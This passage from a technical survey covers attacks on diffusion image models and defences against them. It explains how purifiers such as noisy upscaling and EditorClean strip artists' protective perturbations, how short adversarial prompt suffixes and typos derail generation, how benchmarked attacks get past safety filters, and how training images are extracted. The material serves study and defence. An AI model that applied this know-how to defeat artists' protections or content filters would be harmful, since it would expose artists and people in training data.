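The second term replaces PhotoGuard's fixed limit on each value. A fixed limit allows the same change everywhere, although a change of 8 levels is easier to see in a clear sky than in foliage. LPIPS compares pictures using the features of an image-recognition network, which matches human judgement better than a fixed limit does. With p = 0.05, a perturbation that scores 0.04 adds nothing to the loss, while one that scores 0.07 adds 0.02α.

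Glaze picks the target style T at random from candidates whose distance from the artist's own style lies between the 50th and 75th percentiles, because imitations would still resemble the artist's work if T were too close. Protecting one picture took 1.2 minutes on a GPU or 7.3 minutes on a CPU.

Shan and colleagues had artists judge the results, reasoning that no automatic score can measure whether an imitation captures someone's style. They recruited 1,156 people from the art community for one survey and 151 of them for a longer one. The imitations came from models fine-tuned on the work of four living artists and a selection of historical ones. Participants saw four imitations beside four originals and rated how well the protection had worked.

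In tests with living artists' work and Stable Diffusion, 94.3% of respondents called the protection successful with Glaze, compared with 4.6% without it. The figure was still 87.2% when the artist could protect only a quarter of the pictures in the training set. More than 92% of the artists said they would post pictures altered at p = 0.05. About a third would accept p = 0.2, where the changes are plainly visible, and one artist was "willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection."

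Shan and colleagues also tried to break Glaze. When they added noise to the protected art or compressed it before fine-tuning, Glaze's success rating stayed above 87%. The rating stayed above 85% when they then ran a denoiser or an upscaler, a program that enlarges and sharpens pictures. However, they applied those tools to the finished imitations, after the model had already learned from degraded pictures. Artists also counted an ugly imitation as a success for Glaze, so the forger's own noise could raise the score. By June 2023, people had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times. Its developers told users that it was not a permanent solution and that future attacks might defeat it.

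### AdvDM, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth

AdvDM needs no target picture. It uses the loss that the denoiser's developers minimized in training and pushes it up:

maximize E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖² ], subject to |δ_i| ≤ η for every i

The noisy latent z_t now comes from the perturbed image. AdvDM samples random timesteps and noise, averages the gradients, and uses projected gradient descent to increase the denoiser's noise-prediction loss. Mist combines this loss with a PhotoGuard-style term that pulls the image's latent towards that of a chosen target image.

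AdvDM computes its perturbation against a fixed denoiser, but someone who personalizes a model changes the denoiser's weights, and does so in order to lower this very loss. Anti-DreamBooth takes that into account. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) write the problem as two nested searches:

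max over δ of ( min over θ of E[ L(x + δ; θ) ] )

In the inner search, the forger adjusts the weights θ until the model fits the protected pictures. In the outer search, the owner chooses a perturbation to keep the loss L high even after that adjustment. An exact solution would require a complete fine-tuning run for every candidate perturbation. Anti-DreamBooth instead trains a stand-in model on both clean and partly perturbed pictures and uses its gradients to improve the perturbation.

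All these methods require white-box access to a model, but not to the forger's own copy. Public weights are enough if the forger uses the same model or a similar one.

| Method | Effect of the perturbation | What the picture's owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | Moves the latent towards that of a grey image | Image encoder |
| PhotoGuard, end-to-end attack | Moves the finished edit towards a grey image | The whole editing model and a lot of memory |
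| Glaze | Moves the features towards those of a restyled copy | An image encoder and a style-transfer model |
| AdvDM | Raises the denoising loss | Image encoder, text encoder and denoiser |
| Mist | Raises the denoising loss and moves the latent towards a target | The same as AdvDM |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Keeps the loss high through fine-tuning | The same, plus a guess at the fine-tuning method and extra pictures of the subject |

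To test what happens when the guess about the model is wrong, Shan and colleagues computed perturbations with one image encoder and fine-tuned a model that used another. Artists still rated the protection successful more than 90% of the time. In later tests with other fine-tuning code and other kinds of model, the protection worked much less well.

### Washing the perturbation out

The forger's main countermeasure is purification. DiffPure, a well-known method, noises the protected picture up to some step t and then denoises it:

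x_pure = Denoise( sqrt(ā_t) (x + δ) + sqrt(1 − ā_t) ε )

At step 206 of the original noise schedule, for example, the image is multiplied by about 0.8 and the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.6. A perturbation of 16 brightness levels, which is 0.125 on the model's scale from −1 to 1, shrinks to 0.1. The noise overwhelms the perturbation's chosen signs, and the denoiser fills in what a natural picture would contain. The denoiser also replaces some real detail, so in practice people use less noise, sometimes over several rounds.

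Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on artists' tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They gave the forger only pictures protected with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, 18 from each of five historical and five living artists. The forger then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on these pictures, either directly or after one of four treatments. The most effective treatment, noisy upscaling, adds Gaussian noise to the protected art and then runs an upscaler trained on noisy images. Unlike in the test in which Glaze had held up, the forger cleans the art before fine-tuning and uses a kind of noise that the upscaler can remove.

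For each artist, Hönig and colleagues used ten prompts to generate pairs of imitations, one made from protected art and one from unprotected art, and showed each pair to five people. The success rate is the share of these 50 judgements that favour the imitation made from protected art, so 50% would mean that the protection made no difference. With noisy upscaling, the median artist's rate was above 40% for all three tools. Noisy upscaling worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and living ones (43.5%), which answers an objection that Glaze's developers had raised against IMPRESS, an earlier purification method.

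Glaze did poorly even when nobody tried to remove it. People preferred 30% of the imitations made directly from Glaze-protected art, while the figures in the original Glaze study imply at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues traced the gap to small differences between the fine-tuning script that Glaze's developers used and a standard one from Hugging Face, and artists can't control which script a forger uses.

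The judges were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, because most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part. Artists might have been stricter, but Hönig and colleagues reply that ordinary viewers are potential customers, so their opinion matters commercially. Their claim that the best of the four treatments "always beats" imitation from unprotected art is weaker than it sounds, because the comparison is between the best of four attempts and a single one. Still, a rate above 40% from one simple treatment means that little of the original protection remains.

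### LightShed and the structure of the perturbations

Noisy upscaling processes every picture the same way, whatever tool protected it. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) instead learns what particular tools add. According to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student, LightShed checks whether a known tool has altered a picture, reconstructs the perturbation from what it learned on public examples, and removes it. It detected pictures altered with Nightshade, the concept-poisoning tool, with 99.98% accuracy. The project releases its code only on request and only for research.

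In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (December 2025) explain LightShed's mechanism and examine why it works. LightShed's neural network suppresses a picture's content and outputs an estimate of the perturbation. LightShed then calculates the estimate's entropy, a measure of how varied its values are. If the entropy exceeds about 0.07, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the estimate from it. An unprotected picture should yield an almost blank estimate, with an entropy close to zero.

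Martin and colleagues protected nine pictures with Glaze, with Nightshade, and with Nightshade followed by Glaze, then examined how LightShed's network represented them internally. The protected versions stayed close to their originals but formed small, separate groups by tool. In a separate frequency analysis, the perturbations added energy along directions that were already strong in the picture, such as those of its edges and shading. This makes them hard to see but regular enough for a network to learn.

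LightShed's reported detection rates are 50.0% for Glaze, 93.8% for Nightshade and 100% for the two together. The text presents these as shares of protected pictures, but nine pictures can't produce 50.0% or 93.8%. The figures fit a different experiment, in which Martin and colleagues combined six kinds of noise with six masks at eight strengths and laid the results over one base picture. That makes 288 images, or 48 for each kind of noise, and 24 and 45 out of 48 are 50.0% and 93.8%. The rates therefore measure how LightShed reacts to partly masked, often weakened noise on a single picture, and are weak evidence of how often it would detect Glaze in real use.

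In that experiment, LightShed never detected random noise enlarged fourfold, which was unlike anything in its training. A new protection tool might also go undetected until someone trained a detector on that tool's output.

### Editing with a different model

Most protections target one model, usually a version of Stable Diffusion, but a forger can use another. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, March 2026) measured the effect of this mismatch on 2,100 editing tasks with six protections, including PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist but not Glaze or Anti-DreamBooth. All the perturbations targeted Stable Diffusion v1.5 with a budget of 16/255.

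Zhao and colleagues' purifier, EditorClean, is a FLUX model with a small LoRA. They added Gaussian noise to about 2,000 public pictures and trained the model to redraw each one without it. None of the training pictures were protected. Training took about four hours on one consumer graphics card, and cleaning a picture takes about a minute. To score EditorClean, they compared edits of the cleaned pictures with edits of the originals, so a low FID means that the forger's edits closely resemble edits of unprotected pictures.

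| Protection | Unpurified | JPEG compression | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, budget 16/255 | 69.90 | 47.40 | 33.87 |
| Mist, budget 16/255 | 71.83 | 47.24 | 29.87 |
| AdvDM, budget 16/255 | 60.42 | 49.82 | 24.53 |
| PhotoGuard, budget 8/255 | 42.96 | 28.47 | 20.45 |

EditorClean changes pictures slightly even when there is nothing to remove, and unprotected pictures scored 19.30 after passing through it. So at a budget of 8/255, hardly any of PhotoGuard's effect remained. At 16/255 some of it survived, although adding more noise lowered the score to about 26. Zhao and colleagues also found that a budget this large substantially distorted the protected pictures themselves.

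Zhao and colleagues attribute this to perturbations transferring poorly between models, but their data only partly support that explanation. Moving from Stable Diffusion v1.5 to v2.0 barely helped the forger, lowering the FID for unpurified PhotoGuard pictures from 69.90 to 67.46. Rebuilding the picture with a model of a different design made a larger difference. Zhao and colleagues also recomputed the PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist perturbations against Step1X-Edit, a newer transformer-based editor. The new perturbations disrupted that editor badly until EditorClean removed much of their effect. Owners can therefore disrupt newer models by targeting them, but they have to guess which model the forger will use.

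Purification also restored personalization. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on PhotoGuard-protected pictures of 19 subjects, 23.7% of the generated images showed the right kind of subject. When they purified the pictures with EditorClean first, the share was 61.3%, about the same as for unprotected pictures (59.2%).

Some users may not need to purify protected pictures before editing them. Zhao and colleagues gave protected pictures to five current editors, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Qwen-Image, and all five made the requested edits with about the same quality as on clean pictures. This is weaker evidence than the main benchmark because they show only a few examples and report no scores. If the result holds generally, it undermines PhotoGuard's original purpose of making casual misuse harder, because people could bypass the protection without knowing it exists,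 just by using a popular editor.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reached a similar result without training a purifier. Existing image-to-image models, given a simple text prompt, removed the perturbations in eight case studies covering six protection schemes and outperformed specialized attacks.

### Perturbations built to survive

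*DCT-Shield* (2025) is designed to withstand JPEG compression, which many websites apply to every upload. Earlier methods could survive compression by using stronger perturbations, but these left the pictures visibly noisy. DCT-Shield perturbs the frequency components that JPEG stores instead of the image's pixels.

AntiPure, by Yang and colleagues, makes the purifier itself produce a flawed image. They chose this over a perturbation that would survive purification intact and then disrupt fine-tuning, because the random variation a purifier introduces is far larger than the perturbation. One part of AntiPure's loss strengthens fine detail in small patches of the purifier's predicted clean image, since a purifier controls fine texture less tightly than overall structure. Another part makes the denoiser's predictions at different steps more alike, so that it handles each step less appropriately.

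Yang and colleagues tested this on photos of 50 people from each of two face collections. They protected the photos, purified them with GrIDPure, and then personalized Stable Diffusion with DreamBooth. GrIDPure uses many short rounds of noising and denoising. On one collection, the similarity between generated and real faces was 0.69 for photos that were neither protected nor purified, 0.64 with Anti-DreamBooth and 0.61 with AntiPure. This is a small gain, and the generated faces still resembled the person. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the flaws help viewers recognize a fake.

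Unusually, AntiPure's protection grew stronger with more purification. As the number of purification rounds rose from 10 to 40, the FID of the generated faces rose from 54 to 78 for AntiPure but fell from 125 to 77 for Anti-DreamBooth. A forger would therefore do better against AntiPure by purifying lightly, and would gain nothing from purifying heavily. AntiPure also assumes white-box access to the purifier, which the picture's owner rarely has, because the forger can choose a purifier after the picture is online.

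*MIRAGE* tries to make a commercial service refuse the edit, rather than spoiling the result. Its perturbation causes the service's moderation system to flag a harmless picture as forbidden. This could help against closed services, where PhotoGuard's methods fail, but it doesn't protect against someone who runs an open model without a filter.

Hönig and colleagues showed Glaze's developers their results before publication, and the developers responded with version 2.1, which resists the specific treatments in the study. Version 2.0, released after the user study had ended, did not resist them. Hönig and colleagues reply that version 2.1 does nothing for art that people had already protected with an older version, and that someone could design another treatment against it.

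### Who moves last

The artist has to choose a perturbation before publishing, using the models that exist at that point. The forger chooses the purifier, model and fine-tuning method afterwards, and can wait years for better ones. The protection fails if any of these defeats it. The forger may not even have to wait, since the components of noisy upscaling already existed when Glaze came out.

Replacing an old picture with a better-protected copy helps only if nobody has saved the old one. An internet archive or a training dataset may still contain it, and an artist with a long career usually has many unprotected works in circulation. Hönig and colleagues worry most about artists who trust the tools and publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. Protection varied widely between artists in the study, but none of the tools shows artists how vulnerable their style is.

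Salman and colleagues anticipated the timing problem and proposed that the companies behind diffusion models solve it. A company would supply the perturbation and train each later model to fail on images that contain it, in effect planting a backdoor that benefits the photographer. Old photos would then stay protected against new models from cooperating companies, but a forger could still use another company's model or remove the trigger by purifying the photo first.

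## The five-character prompt attack: small text changes that alter the image

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, found that adding five characters to the end of a prompt can change what the model draws. In one example, adding five characters to a prompt for a black bicycle against a brick wall produced pictures of a robot. Attackers have less room to work with in a prompt than in a photograph, where PhotoGuard can slightly change hundreds of thousands of colour values. A prompt may be only 40 characters long, and a reader can see every change.

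### Searching with the text encoder alone

Since the prompt reaches the denoiser only through the text encoder τ, the untargeted attack looks for characters δ that move the encoding of the prompt c as far as possible from the original:

min over δ of cos( τ(c), τ(c ⊕ δ) )

The cosine similarity is the dot product of the two encodings divided by the product of their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96, and for (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0.

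This formula uses neither an image nor the denoiser, so the attacker can finish the search without requesting any images. Zhuang and colleagues therefore call the attack "query-free". The attacker needs a copy of the text encoder, but Stable Diffusion's is public.

The attack takes little compute because the attacker can search for prompts using a public encoder. Zhuang and colleagues' genetic algorithm tries 20 candidates in each of 50 rounds, or about 1,000 passes through the encoder. An earlier attack needed 10,000 queries to the image model for one adversarial prompt, and each query ran the denoiser many times. The operator of an online service could notice 10,000 strange requests, but a query-free attacker sends only the finished prompt.

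The shortcut assumes that a large change in the encoding produces a large change in the picture. ATM, another attack that Zhang and colleagues describe in their survey, avoids this assumption by working on the finished image. The goal is to make an image classifier mislabel the picture, which requires tracing each word's effect through the entire generator and takes much more computation. *CAHS-Attack* (2025) still uses the shortcut, minimizing the same cosine similarity with the same access to CLIP but a different search method.

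### Erasing one object

The targeted version tries to remove one object from the picture, such as the young man from "a snake and a young man". It first has to find out which numbers in the encoding represent him. Zhuang and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten simple scenes ending in "and a young man", encoded each scene with and without those words, and subtracted one encoding from the other. They then kept the dimensions that the phrase consistently pushed in the same direction:

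I_j = 1 if | Σ_i sign(d_ij) | > 0.9 n, and 0 otherwise

In this formula, d_ij is the change in dimension j for scene i, and n is the number of scenes. With ten scenes, the sum has to exceed 9, so all ten signs must agree, although Zhuang and colleagues call this a majority vote. If the signs were random, about one dimension in 512 would still pass.

The attack then minimizes the cosine similarity over the selected dimensions only:

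min over δ of cos( τ(c) ⊙ I, τ(c ⊕ δ) ⊙ I )

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, which sets all the other dimensions to zero. Suppose the original encoding is (3, 1, 2, 2) and the last two numbers represent the man. Changing it to (3, 1, 2, −2) lowers the similarity over those two dimensions from 1 to 0 and leaves the first two numbers unchanged. But (−3, −1, 2, −2) gives the same score, even though it also flips the signs of the numbers that represent the snake, because the objective doesn't penalize changes to the rest of the picture.

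### The measured effect

Zhuang and colleagues tested both versions on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with 20 prompts written by ChatGPT and ten images per prompt. They measured the results with the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between CLIP's encodings of an image and a text. The text was the original prompt for the untargeted attack and a short description of the object to be removed for the targeted attack. In both cases, a lower score means a more effective attack.

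| Added characters | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.277 | 0.229 |
| Five random characters | 0.271 | 0.223 |
| Greedy search | 0.255 | 0.204 |
| Gradient-based search | 0.226 | 0.189 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.203 | 0.186 |

The random characters, the most informative control, lowered the untargeted score by only 0.006, while the genetic algorithm lowered it by 0.074, about twelve times as much. The damage therefore comes from the choice of characters.

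The prompt in the bicycle example ended in "wall" and the added string began with "E", so Zhuang and colleagues also checked whether the robot came from an accidental reference to the film *WALL-E*. The original prompt scored 0.293. The score stayed about the same when they added only "E" (0.297) or "WALLE" (0.291), but fell to 0.217 with the full string.

The experiment is small, and average scores don't show how many of the 20 prompts failed. The evidence for precise erasure is weaker still, because the targeted scores measure only whether the chosen object became less visible. The claim that everything else stays in place depends on a handful of example pictures.

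### Typos, look-alike letters and sound-alike words

Few people type five random symbols by accident. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) limited their changes to three kinds of error that people commonly make: typos ("rde" for "red"), look-alike characters ("0n" for "on") and sound-alike spellings ("read" for "red").

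Their black-box search deletes each word in turn to see which ones affect the images most, then tries five random errors in the most important word and keeps the most damaging. If the images haven't changed enough, it moves on to the next word. Because the same prompt gives a different picture each time, the search compares sets of images instead of single ones.

Gao and colleagues tested this attack on Stable Diffusion with 100 prompts from each of four sources. The prompts averaged 9 to 12 words. With the more effective of two stopping rules, the search changed about two or three characters per prompt for typos and look-alikes, and five or six for sound-alikes. Three human raters judged 76% to 86% of the attacks successful, depending on the source and the kind of error. These rates exclude prompts where the altered text gave a clearly better picture, and excluding them raises the rates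 somewhat.

The errors behind these figures look human, but a search chose them for the damage they do, so the figures do not mean that an ordinary typing error spoils four pictures out of five. In a preliminary test, the CLIP score fell more than twice as fast with chosen typos and look-alikes as with random ones. A search looks for the worst error that someone could make, while *ProTIP* (2024) estimates how likely the model is to fail when errors occur at random, which is what an illustrator who types quickly needs to know.

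Gao and colleagues also questioned whether the text encoder is the only weak point. They compared a search that aimed only to move the encoding with one that made the images worse while keeping the encoding close to the original. For typos in ChatGPT's prompts, each point of lost text similarity came with a loss of 0.21 points in image–text similarity in the first search and 0.46 in the second. The second search was built to produce that pattern, so the gap doesn't show which part of the model is weaker. It does show that the image can change a lot when the encoding, at least as CLIP summarizes it, changes little, so an attack guided only by the encoding will miss such cases.

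### RIATIG's unrelated-looking prompts

The five-character attack accepts any wrong picture. Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *RIATIG*, instead start from a picture they want and look for a prompt that produces something similar without appearing to describe it:

max over c* of S( G(c*), x_target ), subject to D(c*, c_target) > η

G is the image generator, S measures how similar two images are, and c_target is the ordinary description of the target picture. D is the distance between the two prompts, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their CLIP encodings. D must stay above the threshold η, so the prompts must differ in meaning.

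RIATIG has both a white-box and a black-box version, which explains the surveys' conflicting labels. The white-box version uses gradients from the model's weights to decide which words to change, while the black-box version deletes each word and measures the effect on the image. Both versions have to generate images throughout the search, which the query-free attack avoids.

Liu and colleagues tested six models and report a much higher success rate than five earlier methods achieved. They call the resulting prompts natural, but some of their examples contain misspellings or stray spaces that a careful reader would notice.

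*Character As Pixels* (2023) has the narrower aim of altering one chosen subject, for example turning a brown dog white. It does this with slight changes to the prompt, and it is also a black-box method.

### Telling an attack from an ordinary mistake

Image models make mistakes even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion often leaves out objects when a prompt names several, or gives one object another's colour. Suppose the model omits the dog from 30% of pictures when the prompt is for a cat and a dog, and from 80% after an attack. The attack then accounts for 50 percentage points, but no one can tell from a single picture without a dog whether the attack caused the omission. Using the same starting noise for the original and altered prompts helps isolate the attack's effect, as does a control with random characters. Zhuang and colleagues did both but didn't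 report how often objects disappeared.

A score based on the original caption can count an image as a failure even when the model followed the altered prompt correctly. In *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025), a search that could change any two characters turned "bear" into "beer", "stop" into "shop" and "bananas" into "bandanas", and the model drew what the new words described. The researchers therefore rejected any change that created a new English word, although a few uncommon words, such as "smurf", still got through.

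It is also unclear who would carry out an untargeted attack. People usually type their own prompts and have no reason to ruin their pictures, so an attacker would need a way to change someone else's text, perhaps through a shared template or a browser extension. Zhang and colleagues describe untargeted attacks mainly as a way to find weaknesses in a model, and *ProTIP* notes that researchers use the word "attack" even for innocent human errors.

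### Safety filters

The attacker's motive is clearer with safety filters, because the person typing the prompt wants a picture the service forbids. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 6,432 prompts in 14 categories of forbidden content. A prompt counts as successful if at least one of two generated pictures shows the content, so the success rates are higher than they would be for a single picture.

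Before any attack, individual filters on Stable Diffusion v1.4 reduced the share of successful prompts from 79% to between 12% and 66%. The researchers had written the most effective filter for the benchmark's own categories, so its result probably overstates its effectiveness. They then tried five published attacks, including MMA-Diffusion. Success varied so widely with both the attack and the filter that a single success rate for "safety filters" would mean little. One attack that did well against one filter was the least successful of the five against another. Combining the filters helped but did not stop every attack.

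Newer models produced forbidden content more often. Without a filter, Stable Diffusion 3 did so for 92% of prompts, which the researchers attribute to its better grasp of instructions. But they had used Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX to select the prompts, removing those that failed to produce the intended content, which favours high scores for both models.

### Larger encoders and rewritten prompts

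Abad Rocamora and colleagues repeated the encoder-only attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, a larger model with two CLIP text encoders. They allowed changes anywhere in the prompt instead of adding characters at the end. Changing two characters lowered the CLIP score (multiplied by 100 here) from 31.5 to 23.0 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 31.9 to 24.7 for SDXL. The second encoder gave only slight protection because the attacker can search against both at once.

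The evidence does not cover later designs. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX combine CLIP with T5, a much larger text encoder, and Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a language model. Neither Zhuang and colleagues nor Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked such a system. The typo study used Stable Diffusion and a few examples from DALL·E 2, and the targeted erasure results come only from Stable Diffusion v1.4.

Two other studies suggest that newer systems cope better with everyday errors. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) compared CLIP scores before and after various changes to the wording of prompts. FLUX-1.1-Pro's scores were almost identical, at 32.05 and 32.00. However, these were general-purpose changes rather than ones found by searching against FLUX's encoders, so the result is better evidence about ordinary mistakes than about deliberate attacks.

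Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, compared encoders on an image search task with 190 queries and about a million video frames. With ordinary CLIP encoders, adding a full stop to a query could change which frames ranked highest. An encoder based on the language model Llama 3 was among the steadiest under punctuation changes and typos, but it did poorly on queries cut down to keywords. Image search uses the text encoding differently from a denoiser, so this is indirect evidence about image generation.

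Prompt rewriting could matter more than the encoder. A language model that rewrites prompts would probably correct "rde" and might drop a meaningless suffix. It might also interpret the suffix and add something the user didn't want. None of these attack studies placed a rewriter in front of the encoder, so their results don't measure its effect.

### Training a steadier text encoder

Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that attackers can easily break typo correctors, which are the obvious defence. A filter that rejected every unknown word would catch most five-character suffixes, but it would also reject unusual names and product codes.

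Their own defence, LEAF, retrains the text encoder instead. For each training caption c, it looks for a damaging one-character change c′ and teaches the new encoder τ′ to give the altered caption nearly the same encoding that the original encoder τ gave the clean one:

min over τ′ of E[ max over c′ of ‖τ(c) − τ′(c′)‖² ]

LEAF finds a damaging change quickly by trying a space at each of 50 random positions, keeping the most damaging position, and then trying 50 random characters there. The researchers trained each encoder on 80,000 captions with a single A100 graphics card. Because the new encoder imitates the old one on clean text, it fits into an existing image model without retraining the denoiser.

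They then ran a stronger attack against each encoder, including the retrained ones, and scored the images against the original captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photos:

| Characters changed | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, LEAF | SDXL, original | SDXL, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
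| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

When the attack changed two characters, LEAF prevented about a third of the loss in both models. On clean prompts, LEAF lowered the score by 0.5 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.1 for SDXL. On a second set of captions, from Flickr, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored slightly lower with LEAF than without it when the attack changed only one character (30.37 compared with 30.72).

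LEAF stabilized the encodings much more than the images. After a one-character attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the MS-COCO captions, the similarity between the original and altered encodings was 0.56 with the ordinary encoder and 0.87 with LEAF, yet the image scores for the two encoders differed by less than half a point. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that encoding similarity is an imperfect predictor of the image the denoiser produces.

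The retrained encoder also reduced an unexpected side effect. Two-character attacks on ordinary captions raised the share of pictures blocked by Stable Diffusion 1.5's safety filter from 0.64% to 2.16%, although the attacks weren't designed to produce forbidden content. With LEAF, the share after the attack was 0.62%.

Other uses of CLIP can suffer more. Replacing only the text encoder in the version of CLIP that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, from 76.4% to 73.4%. The rule against creating new English words reduces this loss, because an encoder trained to treat "bear" and "beer" alike loses distinctions that it needs. When the image encoder had also had robustness training, adding LEAF without the rule lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 65.5%, compared with 72.6% with the rule.

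LEAF covers only character changes. Abad Rocamora and colleagues left out attacks that replace whole words because such replacements often change the prompt's meaning. Anyone who downloads a replacement encoder has to trust whoever trained it, since a text encoder can also carry a backdoor.

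## Carlini and others: recovering training images and testing for membership

A diffusion model can reveal training images even when nobody tampers with its inputs. The best-known evidence comes from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023). Later work usually cites it as Carlini and colleagues because the published version lists Nicholas Carlini first.

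The study covers three attacks, which differ in what the attacker has at the start. In training-data extraction, the attacker doesn't have the picture and gets the model to produce a near copy of it. In data reconstruction, the attacker has part of the picture and tries to recover the rest. In membership inference, the attacker has the whole picture and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Extraction reveals more than membership inference but works on far fewer pictures. Membership inference gives only a yes or no, but that can still do harm. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on scans of patients with one disease, a yes reveals that the person scanned was diagnosed with it.

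### Generating images and looking for repeats

Nasr and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion v1.4, whose public training data let them check their results. They expected the model to have memorized images that appeared many times, so they first searched its 160 million training images for near-duplicates. Comparing every pair pixel by pixel would have taken too much computation, so they compared CLIP encodings. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images and generated 500 images from each, or 175 million in total.

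A prompt normally gives a different picture for each starting noise. If many different noises lead to the same picture, the model has probably memorized it. The attack flags a prompt when at least 10 of the 500 images generated from it are all nearly identical to one another. A plain pixel comparison wrongly matched unrelated images that shared a grey background, so the researchers divided each image into 16 tiles and used the distance between the least similar pair of tiles.

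The attack is black-box, but the attacker has to know or guess the captions, which would be harder with a private training set.

To confirm a copy, Nasr and colleagues measured its distance from the original:

ℓ₂(a, b) = sqrt( Σ_i (a_i − b_i)² / d )

Here d is the number of colour values in each image, and each value runs from 0 to 1. An image counted as extracted if the distance was at most 0.15, which is the distance between two images whose values all differ by about 38 of the 255 brightness levels. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by a distance of about 0.02. A prompt for a photograph of Barack Obama gave a recognizable portrait, but it didn't count as extracted because it wasn't close to any single training picture.

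The attack recovered 94 images by this rule. The researchers also inspected the 1,000 most suspicious candidates by eye, which brought the total to 109 near copies, although they write that inspection added 13, which would make 107. Only about one in 3,700 captions gave a copy that met the distance rule, even though the captions were chosen because their pictures were so common. Most of the recovered pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. A recognizable person was the main subject of 58% of the recovered pictures, and 35% carried an explicit restrictive copyright notice.

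### Separate counts for separate models

The abstract reports "over a thousand training examples", ranging from photographs of people to company logos. Most came from models much smaller than Stable Diffusion, trained on the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10. A reader of the abstract could easily conclude that Stable Diffusion produced them all.

Nasr and colleagues trained 16 such models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and generated 65,536 images from each. These models take no captions, so the researchers compared every output with the whole training set. A fixed distance threshold failed because different pictures of blue sky look much alike. Instead, they divided each output's distance to the nearest training image by half the average distance to its 50 nearest. If an output showing sky lies 0.06 from its nearest neighbour and the 50 nearest average 0.07, the score is 0.06 / 0.035, or about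 1.7, and the output is only a similar sky. If the nearest lies at 0.07 and the average is 0.2, the score is 0.7, which suggests a copy.

| Model | Images generated | Training images recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 500 for each of 350,000 captions | 94 by distance, 109 by eye |
| Imagen, Google's unreleased model | 500 for each of 1,000 captions | 23 |
| 16 CIFAR-10 models together | About 1.05 million | 1,280 |
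| Ho and colleagues' public CIFAR-10 model | About 1 million | 232 |
| OpenAI's public CIFAR-10 model | About 1 million | 301 |

The 1,280 images are 2.5% of CIFAR-10, but they came from 16 models combined, and a single public model gave far fewer. Nasr and colleagues say this experiment isn't strictly an attack, since a real attacker wouldn't have the training set to compare against. It is still useful for comparing kinds of model. StyleGAN-ADA, a GAN, which is an older type of model, had the same FID as OpenAI's diffusion model but reproduced 150 training images, half as many as the diffusion model did.

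Imagen reproduced 2.3% of its targets and Stable Diffusion about 0.03%, but these rates aren't directly comparable because Imagen's targets were the 1,000 most-duplicated pictures and Stable Diffusion's were the top 350,000. A second test gives better evidence that Imagen memorized more. The researchers tried to extract unusual pictures, whose CLIP encodings were far from all others. They recovered three of 500 from Imagen, each of which appeared only once in its training set, and none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion. They attribute the difference to Imagen's larger network, longer training and smaller dataset.

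### Extraction with fewer images or no captions

Generating 175 million images takes a lot of computation, and later attacks need far fewer images. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, matched the original attack with several orders of magnitude fewer runs of the network.

*MGE* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a membership test to steer generation. At selected denoising steps, the method estimates the finished image, scores how much it resembles a member of the training set, and uses the gradient to push the image towards a higher score. With 131,072 samples from a CIFAR-10 model, it recovered 141 training images, compared with 55 for generating and filtering. With 250,000 samples from Stable Diffusion v1.5, it recovered 27, compared with 7.

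The method's lead on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the settings. The method splits each half-finished image into four branches and completes them separately. With one, two or eight branches, it recovered only 60 to 73 images, not many more than the baseline. The membership test also matters. With the weakest of three tests, the method recovered 33 images, fewer than it recovered without steering.

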